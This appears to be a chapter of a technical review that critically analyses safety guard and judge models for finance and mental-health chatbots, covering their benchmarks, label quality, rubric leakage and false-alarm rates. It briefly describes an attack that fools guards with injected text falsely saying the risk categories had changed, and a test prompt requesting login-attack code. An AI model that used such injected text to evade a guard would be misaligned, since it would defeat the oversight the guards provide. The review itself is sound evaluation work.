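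The answer-level result is more informative, because only 315 of the 1,020 answers are unsafe. To score 85.4 on answers, FinGuard must have caught at least 75% of the unsafe ones and wrongly flagged at most 15% of the safe ones. A program that ignored the answers and flagged every response to an unsafe query would score only 54, which is still higher than Gemini 3.1 Flash's score, so FinGuard must also have judged the answers themselves.

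Qwen3Guard, a general guard of the same size, scores closest to FinGuard on answers. FinGuard leads it by 12 points, compared with the 21-point lead over Qwen3.5-397B that Dou and colleagues emphasise. The 12-point lead is well beyond chance, with a margin of error of roughly ±5. Qwen3Guard has a middle class for controversial content, which the strict setting counts as unsafe and the loose setting as safe. Its score rises from 19.4 in the loose setting to 73.5 in the strict one, so it evidently classed most of the violating answers as controversial.

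The baselines also had less information than FinGuard. The general models received the same prompt as FinGuard, which contains the risk definitions but none of the experts' decision rules. One of those rules is that an answer giving specific methods for a violation is unsafe even if it is hypothetical or educational. FinGuard could learn such rules from half a million training examples. The guard models ran on their own prompts, so they weren't given the financial categories.

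A fairer comparison would have included gpt-oss-safeguard with the financial categories in its prompt. *FinVault* (2026), a benchmark for financial agents, gives the model a custom policy with six categories of financial risk.

### What the experts changed

FinGuard-Bench is a held-out subset of the pipeline's output. The team drew 30 query-answer pairs per subcategory, with two unsafe pairs for every compliant one. The three experts saw the pipeline's labels and confirmed or changed them, which tends to favour the existing label.

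The experts still changed many labels. The data security category has three subcategories, so it should have started with 60 violating queries and 30 compliant counterparts. After the review, 85 of the remaining 89 queries were labeled unsafe, so the experts must have changed at least 25 of the 30 counterparts from safe to unsafe.

The same calculation for all 11 categories gives at least 85 changes from safe to unsafe and at least 23 from unsafe to safe. This calculation assumes that the two-to-one ratio refers to the query labels. The assumption is probably right, because the minimums add up to 108, the number of revisions that Dou and colleagues report.

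If so, the experts rejected about a quarter of the 350 compliant counterparts in the sample. The counterparts in the training set came from the same process, but nobody reviewed them. If the training set had similar error rates and equal numbers of each label, the pipeline would label about 20% of unsafe queries safe and 4% of safe queries unsafe. According to Natarajan and colleagues' formula, a student trained on those labels would flag a query only if it was at least 60% likely to be unsafe. This figure is rough because the errors cluster in certain categories.

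The results by category fit this account:

| Category | Unsafe queries | F1, always "unsafe" | F1, FinGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data security and IT | 95.5% | 97.7 | 96.3 |
| Consumer rights | 85.2% | 92.0 | 88.8 |
| Corporate governance | 85.2% | 92.0 | 88.4 |
| Regulatory evasion | 82.4% | 90.3 | 86.9 |
| Accounts and payments | 61.9% | 76.5 | 92.9 |
| Corruption | 61.0% | 75.8 | 82.1 |

FinGuard scores below the program that flags everything in the first four categories and above it in the other seven. At least 76 of the 85 rejected counterparts came from those four categories. This partly explains the pattern, because each rejected counterpart raises the program's score, but a student that had learned not to flag such questions would also produce it.

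The scores don't support the suggestion Dou and colleagues draw from them, that violations of clear procedural rules, such as those on data security, are easier to detect than corruption, which requires judging intent. F1 rises with the share of unsafe items, and FinGuard beats the program by 6 points on corruption but trails it by 1 on data security.

Uncorrected labels may also explain why self-play helped so much. It raised F1 on queries by 6.1 points with 30 updates, or about 1,900 queries if each update used one batch of 64. That is very little data for learning new financial rules, but it could be enough to make an overly permissive guard stricter. The safe queries in self-play were also new consultation requests rather than rewritten violations, so their labels were probably cleaner. Comparing precision and recall before and after self-play would show whether the guard mainly became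 stricter.

If the 108 revisions cover both levels, the experts changed only query labels and left every answer label as the Qwen models had voted. The answer-level test would then score FinGuard against labels from the same kind of vote that labelled its training data, reviewed by people who had seen the vote's result. The experts may have been right to accept those labels, but FinGuard would still have had an advantage on borderline answers where the vote consistently favoured one label.

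FinGuard may also have seen the test queries during training. The team split the data by query-answer pair, and each query had about 13 answers. They don't mention removing a test query's other answers, its rewrites or its counterpart from the training set. Splitting by keyword would have kept all of these in the same set.

### Policies from other institutions

A guard trained on national regulations may not have learned a particular bank's rules. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns more generally that a language model with good compliance scores may still fail an institution's own policy controls.

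To test this, Dou and colleagues collected 10 policy documents from sources that FinGuard had not seen. Three experts used them to write 100 violating queries about consumer rights. FinGuard's F1 was initially 68.42. It rose to 93.62 after the team extracted compliance points from the documents and ran more self-play on them.

Like Apple's HarmBench test, this one contains no safe queries, so F1 depends only on recall. Recall is F1 / (2 − F1), which gives 52% before the extra training and 88% after it. The improvement is much larger than chance would explain. But the test doesn't measure how many legitimate questions the adapted guard would block.

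False alarms are a known risk of this kind of training. *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026) reports that heavy supervised fine-tuning made a guard flag harmless inputs more often. Reinforcement learning was meant to correct this, but accuracy on harmless test items fell when the harmless training examples were too similar to those from the earlier stage. FinGuard's self-play includes queries meant to be safe, which should help. Adding 100 ordinary consumer questions to the test would have shown whether those queries reduced false alarms.

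The 52% is notable because it comes from the paper's only financial test with queries written by people. On the consumer-rights queries in FinGuard-Bench, FinGuard's F1 implies a recall of at least 80%. Some of the drop may be due to the unfamiliar policies and some to the human writing, and the test can't separate the two.

### General safety

Financial training did not reduce FinGuard's average score on general safety benchmarks. The table gives average F1 on five sets of queries and three sets of answers.

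| Judge | Queries | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 79.2 | 79.6 |
| FinGuard | 81.0 | 82.4 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict | 86.8 | 85.9 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, loose | 85.5 | 86.8 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen 7B | 86.1 | 72.1 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 75.6 | 71.7 |
| NemoGuard 8B | 71.7 | 79.1 |

Dou and colleagues write that the general guards score higher, but only Qwen3Guard beats FinGuard at both levels. FinGuard also does worse on some tests than its averages suggest. Its F1 on HarmBench is 82.4. If all the prompts in that test are unsafe, as they were in Apple's version, FinGuard missed 30% of them, compared with 5% for Qwen3Guard in its strict setting. A bank would probably want to run a general guard alongside FinGuard.

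### General guards on another set of financial rules

FinGuard-Bench makes general guards look almost useless in finance, but the comparison included only four of them. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *POLY-GUARD*, tested 19 on a dataset that covers eight fields, including law, education and finance. (PolyGuard-Qwen, the guard in the tables above, is a separate project.)

For finance, the team used five documents from Western and international bodies, including the OECD, the US Treasury and FINRA, which oversees American brokers. OpenAI's o4-mini read them two pages at a time and extracted 706 rules about what a language model should not help with. For each rule, it wrote five malicious and five benign requests, 7,060 in all. It then rephrased the malicious ones to sound well-meaning, such as by claiming a benefit to society. o4-mini then answered the requests, and the team kept the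 5,794 exchanges in which it didn't refuse.

The data is balanced, so a program that flags everything scores an F1 of 66.7. The table gives results for some of the guards as percentages.

| Guard | F1, finance | Recall, finance |
|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3B | 90.4 | 86.0 |
| WildGuard | 86.5 | 77.1 |
| LLM Guard, running on GPT-4o | 85.9 | 75.6 |
| Granite Guardian 5B | 85.0 | 74.3 |
| Always "unsafe" | 66.7 | 100 |
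| Llama Guard 2 | 64.6 | 82.8 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 58.5 | 60.6 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 49.6 | 49.0 |
| Azure Content Safety | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Thirteen of the 19 guards scored below the program. Llama Guard 3 8B, the only one that Dou and colleagues also tested, flagged about half of the unsafe items and, judging by its F1, about half of the safe ones. But Granite Guardian 3B, without any training on these rules, caught 86% of the violations and, judging by its scores, wrongly flagged only about 4% of safe items. None of the four best guards here appears in the FinGuard comparison, so that comparison may understate what general guards can do.

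The two datasets also cover different kinds of violation. Kang and colleagues prompted o4-mini to extract only malicious uses, such as laundering money or falsifying audit records, and to skip routine compliance. FinGuard's subcategories also include late regulatory reports, weak supervision of loans and misuse of company seals. A general guard may recognise fraud but not flag a question about backdating a form.

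Results within the finance data show the same pattern. WildGuard's F1 was 0.94 on requests based on a report by the Alan Turing Institute, a British research institute, but 0.77 on those based on FINRA's report. Granite Guardian 3B's F1 dropped less, from 0.92 to about 0.86. FINRA's report is an annual review of how brokers follow their rules, so its prohibitions may be less similar to the harms that general guards train on.

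A good score on ordinary requests is also weak evidence that a guard will resist attack. Kang and colleagues took unsafe requests that five of the strongest guards had all flagged and added text designed to mislead a guard, such as a false claim that the risk categories had changed. Granite Guardian 5B then judged 84% of the finance requests safe, and WildGuard judged 4% safe. Dou and colleagues have not tested FinGuard against general attacks of this kind.

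## Rubrics generated for each example: a judge for financial safety

FinGuard learned its rules from half a million examples, so a bank with different rules would have to train it further. Lim and colleagues instead trained a judge that takes its rules from the prompt, as Prometheus does when it grades quality. Their paper appeared at a workshop of ICML 2026, a large machine-learning conference.

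### One failed criterion is enough

An answer must meet every criterion to count as safe, so a judge that goes by its overall impression will get some verdicts wrong, especially on answers that mix caution with real help.

One test prompt asks for a script to attack a bank's login system. The attacker has stolen passwords and keeps triggering approval requests on the customer's phone until the customer accepts one by mistake. The answer opens with a warning, then provides nearly complete code for loading the passwords, attempting logins, retrying and saving the session cookies. Four untrained models, with 8 to 14 billion parameters, all judged the answer safe. Lim and colleagues attribute this to the answer's claim to be educational. Their trained judge called it unsafe because the disclaimer didn't change what the code could do.

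The team found 46 cases in which their trained judge was right and at least two of the four untrained models were wrong. The answer was unsafe in 32 of them, and the team concludes that untrained models mostly fail by accepting superficial refusals. That conclusion is weak because the published scores imply that 308 of the 520 test items are unsafe. A random 46 items would therefore include about 27 unsafe ones, and a difference of five could easily be chance. The selection also leaves out every case that the trained judge got wrong.

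### Writing a rubric to fit a verdict

The team gives GPT-4.1 the human verdict, has it write a rubric to justify that verdict, and keeps the rubric only if a separate judge prompt produces the same verdict. For the assistant that suggested splitting a cash deposit over two weeks, a suitable criterion would be "The answer must not help anyone avoid a legal reporting duty."

This label-recovery filter is a poor test of a rubric's quality. If the filtering model would reach the right verdict on 90% of the examples without a rubric, a vague rubric would pass about 90% of the time, because the model would fall back on its own judgement. A stricter filter would also have the model apply the rubric to a second answer whose correct verdict is the opposite, and keep the rubric only if the model judged both answers correctly.

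Lim and colleagues acknowledge that the filter can't remove every bias. GPT-4.1 may mostly produce criteria that are easy to put into words and omit requirements that practitioners take for granted. A rubric with such a gap would still pass the filter if its other criteria produced the right verdict.

### Whether the rubric gives the verdict away

A rubric written to justify a verdict may also reveal it. For the bank example, GPT-4.1 could write "The answer must not suggest splitting a cash deposit over two weeks." This describes the answer so closely that the student only has to notice the match. If the assistant had instead declined and explained the reporting duty, a rubric justifying "safe" might require exactly that. The student could learn that specific prohibitions mean "unsafe" and specific duties mean "safe", which would be useless in practice, where it judges every answer by the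 same rubric. The filter wouldn't help, because a rubric that reveals the verdict always passes.

This risk is an inference from the method, and Lim and colleagues don't test for it. An easy test would be to train a simple classifier to predict the human verdict from the rubric alone. If it did much better than chance, the rubrics would be leaking the label.

Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, using HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by clinicians. A small Qwen model judged whether chatbot answers met each criterion, and a classifier that saw only the criterion tried to predict the verdict. The classifier's accuracy, averaged over the two verdicts, was between 80% and 88% depending on which chatbot had answered, compared with 50% by chance. Criteria that the judge marked as not met tended to be longer and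 to contain more words such as "not" and "fail".

However, the clinicians didn't write their criteria to fit a verdict, so this isn't the kind of leakage described above. Some criteria are harder to meet, and a classifier can learn which ones. Still, the result shows that a model can learn a good deal from a criterion's wording. GPT-4.1 knew the verdict when it wrote its rubrics, so those rubrics could contain stronger clues.

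### Writing the rubric before the answer exists

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Labels*, avoid the problem by never showing the rubric writer an answer. Their benchmark, DiagSafe, has 84 categories of harm, each with a page of expert-reviewed policy. For each test prompt, a large model, Hy3, reads the prompt and the policy for its category, then writes an average of 4.5 safety criteria. Each criterion names one specific harm and lists exemptions, such as a refusal or a neutral explanation of a concept. An answer is unsafe if it causes any of the harms and no exemption applies. Lim and colleagues use much the same rule.

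The team collected human verdicts on 236 answers and compared three kinds of instructions. The table shows how often each judge agreed with the human verdict.

| Judge | General safety prompt | Policy for the category | Rubric for the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hy3 | 87.3% | 86.9% | 95.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 85.2% | 84.8% | 90.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.5% | 82.6% | 89.4% |

The category policy made little difference, but a rubric for the individual prompt improved all three judges. The gains for Hy3 and DeepSeek are larger than chance would explain. The small Qwen model gained 5 points, with a margin of error of about ±6 if the two scores are treated as independent. Comparing the scores item by item might well narrow that margin.

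These judges had no special training, so the result shows that specific rubrics help when a judge uses them, but not that they make good training data. The approach suits a benchmark, where the same rubric can be used to grade every model's answer to a given prompt. Screening live traffic with it would require a new rubric for almost every message.

Generated rubrics can also make a judge worse. According to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric research, naively generated rubrics reduced GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench, a test for judges, from 55.6% to 42.9%. On 1,147 hard comparisons, replacing model-written rubrics with human ones improved accuracy by an average of 27%. DiagSafe did better, perhaps because of the policy pages. Experts who reviewed 252 of its rubrics found only one unreasonable.

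### From fixed rubrics to generated ones

Lim and colleagues trained three versions of a 12-billion-parameter judge. The first saw only fixed rubrics, meaning standard texts reused across examples. The second saw fixed and generated rubrics mixed together. The third began with fixed rubrics and gradually moved to generated ones, on the theory that a judge with a stable decision rule will be less confused by imperfect criteria. (Training in a planned order of this kind is called curriculum learning.)

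The schedule is meant to increase the share of generated rubrics linearly. But the paper's formula doesn't match the mix the paper lists for each epoch (one pass through the data), so anyone repeating the experiment would have to choose between the formula and the listed mix.

The test set has 520 financial items with human labels. Each judge evaluated the set three times, using a different rubric each time: one in the style of HarmBench, one in the style of Google's guard model ShieldGemma, and one written for the financial domain. The cross-rubric range is the highest of the three scores minus the lowest. F1 is for the unsafe class, and all figures are in per cent or percentage points.

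| Rubrics in training | Mean accuracy | Range of accuracy | Lowest F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed only | 92.42 | 1.44 | 90.68 |
| Fixed and generated, mixed | 90.64 | 3.60 | 88.36 |
| Fixed first, then generated | 94.41 | 0.76 | 94.92 |

Mixing in generated rubrics made the judge less accurate and less consistent. The rubrics themselves are probably at fault, since all three versions learned from human verdicts, which rules out wrong labels from a teacher. Accuracy barely changed under the HarmBench-style rubric but dropped more under the other two. Variety in training should have the opposite effect, because Lim and colleagues describe those two as further from the training format.

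Averaged over the three rubrics, the staged judge made about 29 errors on the 520 items, compared with 39 for the judge trained only on fixed rubrics. The improvement came entirely from recall. The staged judge missed about 19 of the 308 violations instead of 29 or 30, and both judges wrongly flagged about 10 of the 212 safe answers.

The staged judge made ten fewer errors, which is a modest gain on a test of this size. If it corrected ten errors and made no new ones, the gain is very unlikely to be due to chance, but if it corrected 20 and made 10 new ones, the confidence interval for the gain just includes zero. Its lead of almost 4 points over the mixed version is less likely to be due to chance.

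Neither calculation covers variation between training runs, which Alderete and colleagues found had a standard deviation of 2.0 points for their much smaller encoder. Lim and colleagues say their main results come from a single run, but they also report a standard deviation of 0.15 points across three random seeds for the staged judge under the financial rubric. This is reassuring if the judge was retrained for each seed, but much less so if the seeds only affected how one trained model produced its output.

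The published numbers don't quite fit a single run. The staged judge's lowest accuracy is 94.12%, but 489 correct verdicts out of 520 would be 94.04% and 490 would be 94.23%. Its accuracy under the financial rubric, 94.88%, equals the three-seed average. The main results may therefore be averages, or the team may have excluded some items. The paper also says at one point that the three versions were "trained on" the human-labelled evaluation set. This is probably a mistake for "tested on", because training on that set would make the scores nearly meaningless.

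Even if the gain is real, the order of the rubrics may not have caused it. Lim and colleagues credit both the timing and the proportion of generated rubrics, but their experiment doesn't separate the two. A fourth version, trained on the same overall proportion in random order, would have separated them.

The results are some evidence against severe leakage. A judge that had learned to infer the verdict from the rubric should do badly on fixed rubrics. The staged judge finished its training on generated rubrics, yet it did best. Either the leak was small, or the early training kept the judge from relying on it.

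### Guard and reasoning models on the same test

The next table gives each model's lowest and highest F1 under the three rubrics. The last row is a program that always answers "unsafe".

| Judge | Lowest F1 | Highest F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Staged judge, 12B | 94.9 | 95.7 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 93.2 | 95.5 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 92.4 | 93.1 |
| Fixed rubrics only, 12B | 90.7 | 93.2 |
| Mixed rubrics, 12B | 88.4 | 93.1 |
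| Gemma 3 12B | 87.9 | 92.9 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 86.1 | 93.9 |
| Qwen3 30B, reasoning | 85.7 | 93.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 71.2 | 87.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.9 | 85.0 |
| GuardReasoner 3B | 61.4 | 88.4 |
| Always "unsafe" | 74.4 | 74.4 |

The accuracy of some models depends heavily on how the rubric is written. GuardReasoner, a small guard model that reasons before giving a verdict, was 87.3% accurate with the ShieldGemma-style rubric and 63.7% with the financial one. Llama Guard 3 caught 95% of the violations under the financial rubric, but it also flagged about 67 of the 212 safe answers.

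Lim and colleagues claim that their judge beats models of up to 30 billion parameters in both peak accuracy and stability, but both leads are tiny. Under the financial rubric, the staged judge is 0.26 points more accurate than gpt-oss-safeguard, the open guard model that also did well on the BARRED tasks. This is a difference of one or two items. The staged judge's F1 range is 0.76 points, compared with 0.77 for gpt-oss, the general model from the same company. Its advantage over gpt-oss-safeguard is clearer under each model's worst rubric, where it makes around ten fewer errors, but even that is within the margin of error if the scores are treated as independent.

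The comparison includes no closed frontier judge, not even GPT-4.1, which wrote the training rubrics, so it doesn't show whether the trained judge performs as well as GPT-4.1. The results support only the claim that a trained 12B judge can match open reasoning models of 20 billion parameters on this test. This could still save money, because a reasoning model generates reasoning text before each verdict.

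A company that needs only one policy might not have to train a judge. Qwen2.5 14B scored 93.9 with its best rubric, which is higher than the judge trained on fixed rubrics scored with any of the three rubrics. Testing several versions of its policy on a few hundred labelled examples would be a sensible first step.

### What a small range can hide

A judge that ignored the rubric completely would have a range of zero, as does the program that always answers "unsafe". The test can't rule this out because it compares the judge's verdicts under all three rubrics with the same human labels, which assumes that the rubrics express one policy in different ways. If the rubrics differed in substance, as the bank's rubric and the general one did in the deposit example, some answers should receive different verdicts.

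The range also compares only overall accuracy, so it doesn't show how many individual verdicts changed. At 94.12% accuracy under one rubric and 94.88% under another, the judge could have changed its verdict on as few as 4 items or as many as 57. Counting the changed verdicts would have measured consistency directly. Li and colleagues similarly measure agreement between different judges applying the same instructions. The kappa between pairs of judges was 0.56 to 0.77 with general safety prompts and 0.83 to 0.86 with their rubrics.

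Recall varied more than accuracy. The staged judge caught 95.7% of violations under the financial rubric but 92.8% under its worst rubric, so the number missed rose from about 13 to 22. Fewer false alarms partly offset this, which kept accuracy almost constant. For a bank, nine more missed violations may matter more than steady accuracy. The change in recall is also weak evidence that the judge responds to the rubric.

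Lim and colleagues then reworded the financial rubric in three ways. The first replaced words with synonyms, except for names and technical abbreviations. The second changed the questions from what the answer did to what it could cause. For example, a question about whether the answer disclosed personal data became one about whether it could lead to disclosure. The third combined both changes.

| Financial rubric | Accuracy | Recall |
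|---|---|---|
| Original, mean of three seeds | 94.88 | 95.68 |
| Synonyms | 94.81 | 95.78 |
| Change of perspective | 94.81 | 95.78 |
| Both changes | 95.00 | 96.43 |

The three reworded versions differ by one item in accuracy and two in recall. The judge evidently handles unfamiliar wording, but these results don't support the team's stronger conclusion that it follows the rubric's meaning. "Could cause disclosure" is a broader test than "disclosed", so a judge that read the rubric closely might flag more answers, but the judge flagged 309 with the change of perspective, the same number as with synonyms.

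A test of whether a judge follows its rubric must change the rubric in a way that changes the correct verdict. When Bagaria and colleagues reversed the criteria for their small Qwen judge, the judge reversed its verdict in only 17% of cases for one chatbot's answers and 32% for another's. A later section covers tests of whether trained safety judges follow a changed policy.

The evidence for the staged judge also comes from a single domain, and perhaps a narrow part of it. The financial rubric's technical abbreviations include terms for one-time passwords and known software vulnerabilities, and the published example is an attack on a login system. A judge that does well in these tests might do less well on FinGuard-Bench's questions about lending, reporting and investment advice. The team did not test rubrics that an attacker had rewritten to weaken particular criteria.

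### OpenRubrics: rubrics from pairs of answers

*OpenRubrics* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) generates rubrics from pairs of answers instead of from one answer and a verdict. The goal is a judge that picks the better of two answers, mainly to provide rewards for training chat models. The pairs come from public datasets of general, scientific and medical requests. In some of these datasets, other models had decided which answer was better.

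1. GPT-4.1-mini reads a request, the preferred answer and the rejected one.
2. It writes two kinds of criteria. Hard rules are explicit requirements in the request, such as a length limit. Principles are general qualities that distinguish the better answer, such as staying on topic.
3. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite compares the two answers using the rubric. If it picks the wrong one, the program discards the example.
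4. Two small Qwen3 models train on what remains. One learns to write a rubric from the request alone, and the other learns to choose between two answers using a rubric.

(Some requests have a ranked list of answers. In that case the rubric must get at least half of the pairs right, and only those pairs stay in the training set.)

The filter has the same weakness as label recovery, because a good judge often picks the right answer without the rubric's help. Even if the judge guessed, a useless rubric would pass half the time. But the filter does test the rubric on two answers at once, and a criterion that both answers meet can't help the judge choose between them.

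OpenRubrics also has two safeguards against leakage. The instructions to GPT-4.1-mini forbid any criterion that mentions a specific fact, name or topic from the answers. And in use, the rubric writer receives only the request, so it has no information about which answer is better. Some leakage is still possible in training. If GPT-4.1-mini lists "avoids unnecessary elaboration" mostly when the shorter answer won, the judge can learn to treat that principle as a sign that the shorter answer is better. The ban on specifics would also be hard to apply to safety rules, since a criterion about cash-reporting duties has to mention them.

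The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over ten tests, along with two of the individual tests.

| Judge | Average | Ordinary chat | Precise instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRubrics judge, 8B | 70.1 | 88.2 | 34.4 |
| OpenRubrics judge, 4B | 68.4 | 87.2 | 35.6 |
| Qwen3 8B, untrained, writing its own rubrics | 57.7 | 74.2 | 8.1 |
| RM-R1 7B, best rival of similar size | 61.7 | 83.0 | 20.6 |
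| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, no rubric | 64.9 | 89.6 | 13.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, rubrics by GPT-4.1-mini | 71.3 | 79.6 | 42.5 |

Training on the filtered rubrics added 12.4 points to the untrained model's average and brought it close to its teachers' average. A majority vote over five attempts raised the 8B judge to 73.0, above the teachers' 71.3, but the teachers' score came from a single attempt. On HealthBench, a version trained on scientific and medical data scored 68.3, compared with 51.8 before training and 66.9 for the best other model of similar size.

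Almost four-fifths of the 8.4-point lead over that rival's average comes from five tests of whether an answer follows detailed instructions. Hard rules make this kind of checking easier. In Liu and colleagues' example, the request asks for fewer than two paragraphs, but two rival judges choose a longer answer because it is more vivid. On ordinary chat, the rubrics lowered Gemini's accuracy by 10 points. Applying a safety policy with explicit prohibitions is more like checking detailed instructions than judging ordinary chat, though none of the ten tests measures safety.

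Using this method for safety would also require different pairs. In the safety datasets that Kumar and colleagues examined, the preferred answer is often still harmful, so a rubric that explains the preference may only distinguish bad answers from worse ones. Keeping only the pairs with a safe preferred answer and an unsafe rejected one would leave about 11,000, more than ten times as many examples as BARRED used per task.

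## Mental-health conversations: MindGuard and the Mila suicide guardrail

A breach of a financial rule usually shows in the request or the answer, but in a conversation about mental health, the same sentence can be harmless or urgent depending on what the person said earlier. "I can't do this anymore" might be about a job or about suicide. Real examples are scarce because crises are rare and the conversations are private, so developers have begun to simulate patients with models.

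*MindGuard* (Farinhas, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2026) describes two guard models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, that the digital-health company Sword Health trained using this approach. Each model classifies whether a user's message, given the conversation before it, calls for a safety response, such as giving a crisis line or bringing in a clinician. The models don't check the chatbot's replies.

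### Three categories of risk

The team and a group of psychologists chose three categories. "Self-harm" covers signs of imminent risk of suicide or self-injury, including indirect ones such as extreme hopelessness. "Harm to others" covers threats against identifiable people and abuse or neglect of a dependant. Everything else is "safe", even if it is painful to read. This includes messages about past trauma, depression without suicidal thoughts, or "drowning in work".

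The two kinds of harm are separate because clinicians have different duties in each case. A suicidal patient needs an assessment and a safety plan, while a credible threat to someone else can oblige the clinician to warn or report.

General-purpose guards mostly detect sensitive topics, so they tend to flag safe messages that mention death or self-harm. Sword Health argues that these false alarms erode trust and discourage people from saying how they feel.

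### A simulated patient and a simulated therapist

The training data came from conversations between two models:

1. The team wrote about 300 scenarios by hand with advice from clinicians. Each scenario sets out the patient's background, way of talking and course of risk, such as gradual escalation.
2. GLM-4.6, a large open model, played the patient. Two of the company's own models played the therapist without seeing the scenario.
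3. GLM-4.6 then read all of the patient's messages in order and labelled each one. It did this five times, and the program kept the majority label.

In one scenario, a lonely person makes small talk for five turns, then wonders whether anyone would notice if they disappeared. They first express a wish to die in the eighth turn. The script marks these stages as safe, borderline and unsafe. But the training labels came from the later reading, so a simulated patient who departed from the script didn't automatically create a wrong label.

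The resulting dataset had 5,812 messages, of which 62% were labelled safe, 21% self-harm and 17% harm to others. The team fine-tuned two sizes of Qwen3Guard, the general guard from the FinGuard comparison, for three passes over the training data, which took only about 136 weight updates.

One weakness of the labelling step is that GLM-4.6 could see the rest of the conversation, but the guard has to decide without it. GLM-4.6 might label turn 6 unsafe because the lonely patient becomes suicidal in turn 8. A guard trained on such labels would learn to react earlier, which could improve recall but also cause more false alarms.

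GLM-4.6 also labelled messages that it had written. As with BARRED's judges, repeated readings by the same model can't correct a mistake that it makes consistently. Farinhas and colleagues don't report comparing these labels with psychologists' verdicts. Having psychologists label a few hundred of the synthetic messages would have made that comparison possible.

### Psychologists in the role of patients

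Ten licensed psychologists played the patients in the test, using seven character types that included a young marketing coordinator, an electrician and a school principal. In each conversation, a psychologist chatted with one of the company's models for 25 minutes and wrote at least 10 messages. The test therefore contains human writing by people who know how patients talk, although they were acting.

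Three other psychologists labelled 67 of these conversations. For each message, they saw only what had come before it, as the guard does. By majority vote, they labelled 42 of the 1,134 messages (3.7%) unsafe. These came from 17 conversations and were split almost equally between the two kinds of harm.

All three psychologists gave the same label to 94.4% of messages. Most of those messages were plainly safe, so Krippendorff's alpha, which was 0.57, is a more informative measure of agreement. It resembles Cohen's kappa but works for any number of raters.

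The two agreement figures imply that the psychologists were unanimous on only about 24 of the 42 unsafe messages and split two to one on the other 18. About 45 more messages were labeled safe although one psychologist judged them unsafe. This estimate assumes that nearly all disagreements were about whether a message was safe, not which kind of harm it showed. Those 45 are about 4% of the safe messages, so a guard could have a 4% false-alarm rate even if every false alarm was on a message that one psychologist had judged unsafe.

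### False alarms at high recall

Farinhas and colleagues set each guard's threshold to catch 90% or 95% of the unsafe messages, then counted how many safe ones the guard flagged.

| Guard | AUROC | False-alarm rate at 90% recall | False-alarm rate at 95% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| MindGuard 8B | 0.982 | 3.1% | 5.4% |
| MindGuard 4B | 0.981 | 4.1% | 5.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.970 | 6.6% | 8.8% |
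| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 0.960 | 8.4% | 13.3% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict | 0.953 | 15.0% | 25.7% |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 0.934 | 21.9% | 32.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 0.795 | 82.2% | 93.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 0.740 | 71.3% | 79.9% |

MindGuard started from Qwen3Guard, so comparing the two gives the best evidence that the synthetic conversations helped. Training cut the false-alarm rate at 95% recall by almost four-fifths. Some of that improvement probably comes from learning the new categories, since Qwen3Guard uses its own fixed list.

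MindGuard's lead over Llama Guard 3 8B, which did receive the new categories in its prompt, is much less certain. At 95% recall, MindGuard 8B wrongly flagged about 59 safe messages and Llama Guard about 96. But the thresholds depend on a handful of difficult unsafe messages. Going from 90% to 95% recall means catching two more of the 42 unsafe messages, and this added about 25 false alarms for MindGuard. With a few different unsafe messages in the test set, the gap could therefore have been much smaller. The AUROC figures have standard errors of roughly 0.015 to 0.02, so the difference of 0.012 could also be chance.

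The very poor result for gpt-oss-safeguard 20B may be partly due to the scoring method. The team ranked messages by the probability each guard assigned to the word "unsafe". When a model reasons first, its reasoning has usually settled the verdict before the model writes it, so that probability is close to 0 or 1 and ranks borderline messages badly. Comparing plain verdicts would have been a fairer test of this model.

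The comparison includes no frontier judge. It also leaves out GLM-4.6, the teacher model that labelled the training data, so it doesn't show how close the students came to it. The results support the claim that, on this test, a small guard trained on synthetic conversations can do at least as well as existing guard models, including one with 120 billion parameters.

A second experiment placed the guards inside a chat system. A model played patients who began with everyday stress and revealed a crisis at a set point, following each of 145 scripts five times. When a guard flagged a message, the program instructed the chatbot to respond to the risk. With GLM-4.6 as the chatbot, MindGuard 4B reduced the share of crises that got no proper safety response from 25.1% to 7.6%. The 120B version of gpt-oss-safeguard reduced it to about 14%.

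However, GLM-4.6 judged these outcomes, and MindGuard was trained on its labels of what counts as a crisis, which may have given MindGuard an advantage over the other guards. The scripts also resembled MindGuard's training scenarios.

### When only one message in a hundred is unsafe

A false-alarm rate of 5% sounds low, but precision falls sharply when violations are rare, as the invented judge in the first section showed. Let r be recall, f the false-alarm rate and π the share of messages that are unsafe. The precision of the alarms is

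rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

If 1% of messages are unsafe, a guard with 95% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate would catch 95 of the 100 unsafe messages in every 10,000 and wrongly flag 495 of the 9,900 safe ones. Only 95 of its 590 alarms, or about 16%, would be real crises. For half the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall below 1%.

In MindGuard's test set, 3.7% of messages are unsafe, compared with 38% in the training data. If the messages are otherwise alike, one with an even chance of being unsafe under the training proportions has only about a 6% chance under those of the test set. Precision on the test set was about 40% at 95% recall. Measuring precision at a fixed recall hides the problem of the different proportions, because the team chose the thresholds after seeing the test scores. A developer would have to choose a threshold beforehand, preferably using labelled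 conversations with a realistic share of crises.

False alarms also accumulate over a conversation. The test conversations averaged 17 user messages. If a guard wrongly flags 5% of safe messages and its errors are independent, 58% of entirely safe conversations of that length will contain at least one false alarm. The true figure is probably lower, since one person's phrasing may cause several errors, but a system that interrupted the conversation at every alarm would still disturb many people who were in no danger.

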